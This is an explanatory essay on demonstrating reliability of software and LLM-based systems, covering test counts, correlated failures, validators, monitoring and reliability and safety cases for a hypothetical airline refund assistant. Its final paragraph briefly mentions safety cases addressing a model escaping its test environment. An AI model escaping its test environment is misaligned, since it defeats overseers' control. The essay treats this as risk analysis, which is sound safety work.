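If a system fails on a share p of demands, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A system that fails more often than that has less than a 5% chance of passing them all, so n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If one test fails, the one-in-a-million claim requires 4.7 million tests in total.

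A failure rate is incomplete without a confidence level, because the same tests support stronger claims with less confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the airline can claim a failure rate below one in 500 with 99.75% confidence, but a rate below one in 10,000 with only 26%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and follow the operational profile. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 answers, but a systematic fault shows up only if one of the 100 questions triggers it, so the bound on such faults is 3% rather than 0.1%. Tunctürk and colleagues' test included 267 valid calls but covered only nine chemicals, so they put its effective size somewhere between 9 and 267.

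The rule also assumes the airline tests one finished system. If the airline rewrites the prompt after each failure and starts again, some version will eventually pass by luck. Among 20 versions that each fail on average once in 1,000 demands, the chance that at least one passes all 3,000 tests is 64%.

Finally, someone has to recognize each failure. Computers can now easily run millions of tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the main doubt is then whether the scoring is right. If a person needs a minute to score each answer, 3,000 answers take 50 hours and 3 million take about 25 years of full-time work. Another model could score them in a day, but it might make some of the same mistakes as the assistant and pass those wrong answers.

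### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is not unreasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

The same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000.

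The difficulty comes from the number of inputs as much as from the number of hours. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take 1.3 years. An LLM assistant is closer to this second case, because it answers separate questions and many copies can run at once. But if it receives 10,000 questions a day and fails on one in a million, it still gives a wrong answer about every 100 days.

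Engineers can also correct each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system in which, by the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and found that the last correction needed to reach the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

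Prior beliefs therefore matter a great deal. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000. To give it even odds of running for a million hours, they must have started with roughly that belief.

### Evidence from design and from use

The manufacturer's record is one basis for such a belief. If ten earlier products built by the same method all met their target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That is far too weak to support a claim of one in a billion, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof can be much stronger, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining several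 kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Long use can demonstrate very high reliability, but only after people have accepted the risk of using the system. American telephone exchanges reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990. A good record can't rule out a systematic fault whose triggering conditions have not yet arisen.

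Engineers disagree about what follows from this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some experts want to give up on failure probabilities for design faults, while others want to certify software on good practice alone because, they argue, such probabilities are impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. They also deny having set any fixed numerical limit, though later authors often credit them with one. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who only follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, which addressed extreme reliability.

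A designer can also avoid having to demonstrate an extremely low failure rate. *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well. The airline could likewise demonstrate an error rate of one wrong answer in 1,000 and limit refunds so that it can afford that many errors.

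### Why component figures can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the airline's model is wrong on 5% of questions and the validator's supplier reports that it misses 10% of errors. Multiplying gives an undetected failure on 0.5% of questions. The calculation is right if the supplier measured the 10% on this model's wrong answers to this airline's customers, since

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted, given that it is wrong).

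The supplier probably tested the validator on different errors from the airline's. Suppose the validator misses 2% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones, and one in six errors in the supplier's test was subtle. It would then miss 10% overall, as advertised. If half of the airline's errors are subtle, the validator misses 26% overall, and undetected failures rise to 1.3% of questions.

If the airline knows nothing about how the validator handles its model's errors, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. More generally, if two components fail on shares *a* and *b* of the same demands, both fail on at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and narrowing them requires more information. They are often too wide to be useful. Four agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks might all succeed on anywhere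 from 0 to 75% of them, while multiplying the four rates gives 32%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that when components tend to fail together, multiplying their individual probabilities underestimates the reliability of a chain in which every part must work and, dangerously, overestimates the reliability of a system with a backup.

When failures are rare, wrongly assuming that they are independent can lead to an enormous underestimate of the risk. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million times. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong vote in an hour is about one in 90 million. If errors always occur in two programs at once, it is about one in 200. No feasible test can establish independence at this level. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing has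 a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, even though joint failures are over 300 times as common as independence would predict.

Language models fail often enough that the airline can measure the undetected failure rate directly instead of calculating it by multiplication. It can label 1,000 of the assistant's answers as right or wrong and count the wrong ones that the validator accepted. If there are five, the estimated rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

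### A guaranteed floor from partial measurements

A developer may have tested parts of a system together but never the whole system. Bhardwaj's group show what can still be guaranteed about the whole. Suppose a system works only if three agents all succeed, each agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and tests show that each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. Agents A and B both succeed on 46.5% of tasks, and so do A and C. Both sets of tasks fall within the 60% on which A succeeds, so they must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of tasks. All three can't succeed together more often than a pair does, so the system's success rate is between 33% and 46.5%, whatever causes the agents to fail together.

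Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The researchers measured how often each agent and each pair succeeded, and put a confidence interval around each of those ten figures. They then used a *linear program*, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value that a set of constraints allows. It gave the lowest chance that all four agents succeed, across all probabilities for the 16 patterns that fit the intervals. This lower bound holds with 95% confidence, provided the tasks are drawn independently from one fixed mix.

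On 717 tasks with four agents running the same model, the lower bound on how often all four succeed was 24.55%. Adding the four rates at which three agents succeeded together raised it to 41.16%. All four agents actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of tasks, since with exact measurements the fourteen figures would have put the rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

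The certificate was unnecessary in this experiment because all four agents had worked on the same tasks, so the researchers could count the joint successes. An ordinary 95% lower bound on the joint success rate is about 50%. The paper puts this direct bound first when it is available. The certificate is more useful to a company that has logs of, say, the search program with the model and the model with the validator, but no logs of all three together. It can't handle very large systems, because each added agent doubles the number of patterns.

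An engineer might prefer to use a statistical model to estimate a single figure between 33% and 46.5%. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that one hidden influence, such as the difficulty of the task, affects all the agents. Fitted to the three-agent example, it gives a 39.2% chance of joint success. But a system whose true chance of joint success is 33% can produce exactly the same results for single agents and for pairs.

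Bhardwaj's group simulated such a system and used the fitted model to calculate a lower bound that should have been valid 95% of the time. It was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around 39.2%, which excluded the true value. When the simulated system matched the model, the bound was valid in 94 to 96% of trials. The researchers deliberately chose the least favourable system, so the result shows that the bound can fail this way, but not that it usually does. Still, the engineer could detect the error only by measuring all three agents together, which fitting the model was meant to avoid.

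### A second channel that may be perfect

In one special design, multiplication is safe. Suppose that either of two channels can prevent an accident, as in some reactor shutdown systems. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple, and its designers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have none. For this case, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derive

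P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on the demand) × P(B is imperfect).

The system never fails if B is perfect, and fails at most as often as A does if B is imperfect. B either contains a fault or doesn't before a demand arrives, so a hard demand that defeats A doesn't make B more likely to contain one. Multiplying A's probability of failing on a demand by B's probability of being imperfect therefore gives an upper bound on the system's probability of failing. B's probability of failing on a demand can't be used instead, because the same hard demand might defeat both channels.

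If A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Showing that A meets its limit takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, whereas showing the system's limit by testing it as a whole would take 300,000.

Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines *perfect* software as software that never fails in operation with respect to its critical claims, however long it runs. B may therefore have an ugly display and still be perfect. Rushby's *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* suggests treating the probability of imperfection as the share of imperfect channels among all those that might have been developed. The installed channel either has a fault or doesn't, so the one in 100,000 is an average of a 99% chance of a system that never fails and a 1% chance of one that may fail as often as once in 1,000.

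The 1% is the weak point, because justifying it from experience alone would take 98 earlier channels, all perfect, by the formula for a manufacturer's record. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, so assessors mostly have to use judgement.

An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the developer is careful, A fails on 0.02% of demands and B has a 2% chance of being imperfect. If the developer is careless, the figures are 0.18% and 18%. Multiplying the averages gives one failure in 10,000 demands, but averaging the two products gives one in about 6,100. This is Eckhardt and Lee's variance effect again, with uncertainty about the developer in place of variation in the difficulty of inputs. Littlewood and Povyakalo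 address this kind of uncertainty in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

### Which validators could qualify

An LLM judge can't be the second channel because it is practically certain to fail on some input. Its probability of imperfection is therefore practically 1, and the bound is no lower than the first channel's failure rate. The same is true of a trained verifier or classifier, however low its measured miss rate.

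A short program that refuses any refund above the fare paid is a good candidate. Suppose the model proposes an excessive refund on 1% of demands and the program has a 2% chance of containing a relevant fault. Overpayments then occur on at most 0.02% of demands. The fault could also lie outside the code. If the program reads fares from a database that sometimes lists the wrong currency, the program is imperfect for this purpose even though its code is correct.

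Such a program also protects against attackers better than a checker with a low miss rate does. Even if an attacker learns to make the model propose an excessive refund every time, the airline loses money only if the cap is faulty, and the chance of that is still 2%.

A proof checker with a small core might justify the claim that it never accepts an invalid proof, and a format check might justify the claim that every required field is present, but neither claim covers anything else. The airline's fallback might copy the policy paragraph perfectly, but the search program could still have found the wrong paragraph. No existing validator is simple enough to be a plausible candidate for such a claim about the truth of free text.

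### What voids the evidence

All these figures describe one system in one use. Bhardwaj's group limit their certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that they tested, and warn against relying on it after a model upgrade. Pan and colleagues want developers to record any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects.

Even an improvement to the system can invalidate a previously measured figure. Suppose the airline installs a better model that is wrong on 3% of questions instead of 5%, but 80% of its errors are subtle. The validator, which missed 26% of the old model's errors, now misses 40%. Undetected failures fall only from 1.3% to 1.2% of questions, whereas a calculation using the old miss rate would give 0.8%. A new prompt can have the same effect, and a new tool can add kinds of failure that no earlier test included.

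A change of customers alters the average error rate even if the model stays the same. If the airline has measured the error rate separately for each kind of question, it can recalculate the average for the new mix of questions. If it has only the overall figure, it has to test again. A proof that the refund cap works does not need to be redone after a change of model, as long as the cap and the records it reads stay the same.

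Frequent changes therefore limit how strong a claim can be. If the airline changes something important every month, renewing a claim of one in 1,000 takes 50 hours of scoring each time. Renewing a claim of one in 100,000 would take about 30 people working full time for the whole month, so they would finish only when the next change was due.

### Watching the system in use

Pan's group adapt reliability engineers' methods for keeping evidence current. They start with a *failure mode and effects analysis*, a table that lists each way the system can fail, the likely causes, the signs that would reveal it and the measures that would prevent or limit it. They extend the table beyond the model's errors to cover the loop in which an agent chooses tools and decides when to stop, the limits on what the agent may do, and the connections between agents and the people who supervise them. For the airline,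 one row might cover a change in policy. The sign would be errors on a fixed set of test questions, and the response would be to retest the affected topics and send questions about them to staff in the meantime.

After release, engineers record each failure, find its cause, correct it and check whether failures have become rarer. To check this, they need to know how much the system was used. Pan's group illustrate this with tests of driverless cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported 224 occasions when a car left autonomous mode, the most of four companies, but its rate was the lowest, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox reported 58, at a rate seven times as high. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's apparent fall of 2% could have been chance. A count of complaints about a chatbot is just as hard to interpret without the number of questions it answered.

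The airline could have staff check 100 randomly chosen answers a day. If the rate of undetected failures jumped to 1%, they would find at least one within three days 95% of the time.

Someone who checks the results every day and declares success when they look good will declare it too often. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this with a test that treats each result as a bet. To test whether reliability is above 80%, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If reliability is 80% or lower, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, no matter when anyone looks. Reaching 20 units, which 26 successes in a row from the start would do, certifies that reliability is above 80%. The certificate remains valid even if the system later gets worse (in one check it remained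 valid through 340 failures in a row), so the airline would still need a separate alarm to detect a decline.

### Reliability cases and safety cases

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers state exactly what they claim for a system, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Pan and colleagues advise writing such a claim down as a *reliability case* before giving an AI system more autonomy. The airline's reliability case might read as follows, with their headings and invented entries.

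| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Tell customers whether the current policy allows a refund |
| Operating conditions | Questions in English about the airline's own tickets |
| Failure | A wrong conclusion reaches the customer; a handover to staff doesn't count |
| Measure | Undetected failures per 1,000 questions |
| Test evidence | None in 3,000 different questions drawn at random from recent logs |
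| Monitoring | Staff check 100 random answers a day |
| Limits and renewal | Excludes deliberate attacks; lapses when the model, prompt, policy pages or tools change |

This supports a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than one undetected failure in 1,000 questions. Pan's group filled in the headings for driverless cars, not for a language model. They acknowledge that no public field records of AI agents yet link each failure to the amount of use and the exact configuration, so nobody has tested how well these methods predict agents' failures.

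A *safety case* is a similar document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Such a case has to address dangers like a model escaping its test environment. A count of clean tests is poor evidence about these dangers, because a single failure could be serious and the conditions in use may differ from those in the test. OpenAI's case also can't replace the airline's own, which depends on the airline's prompt, documents and customers.
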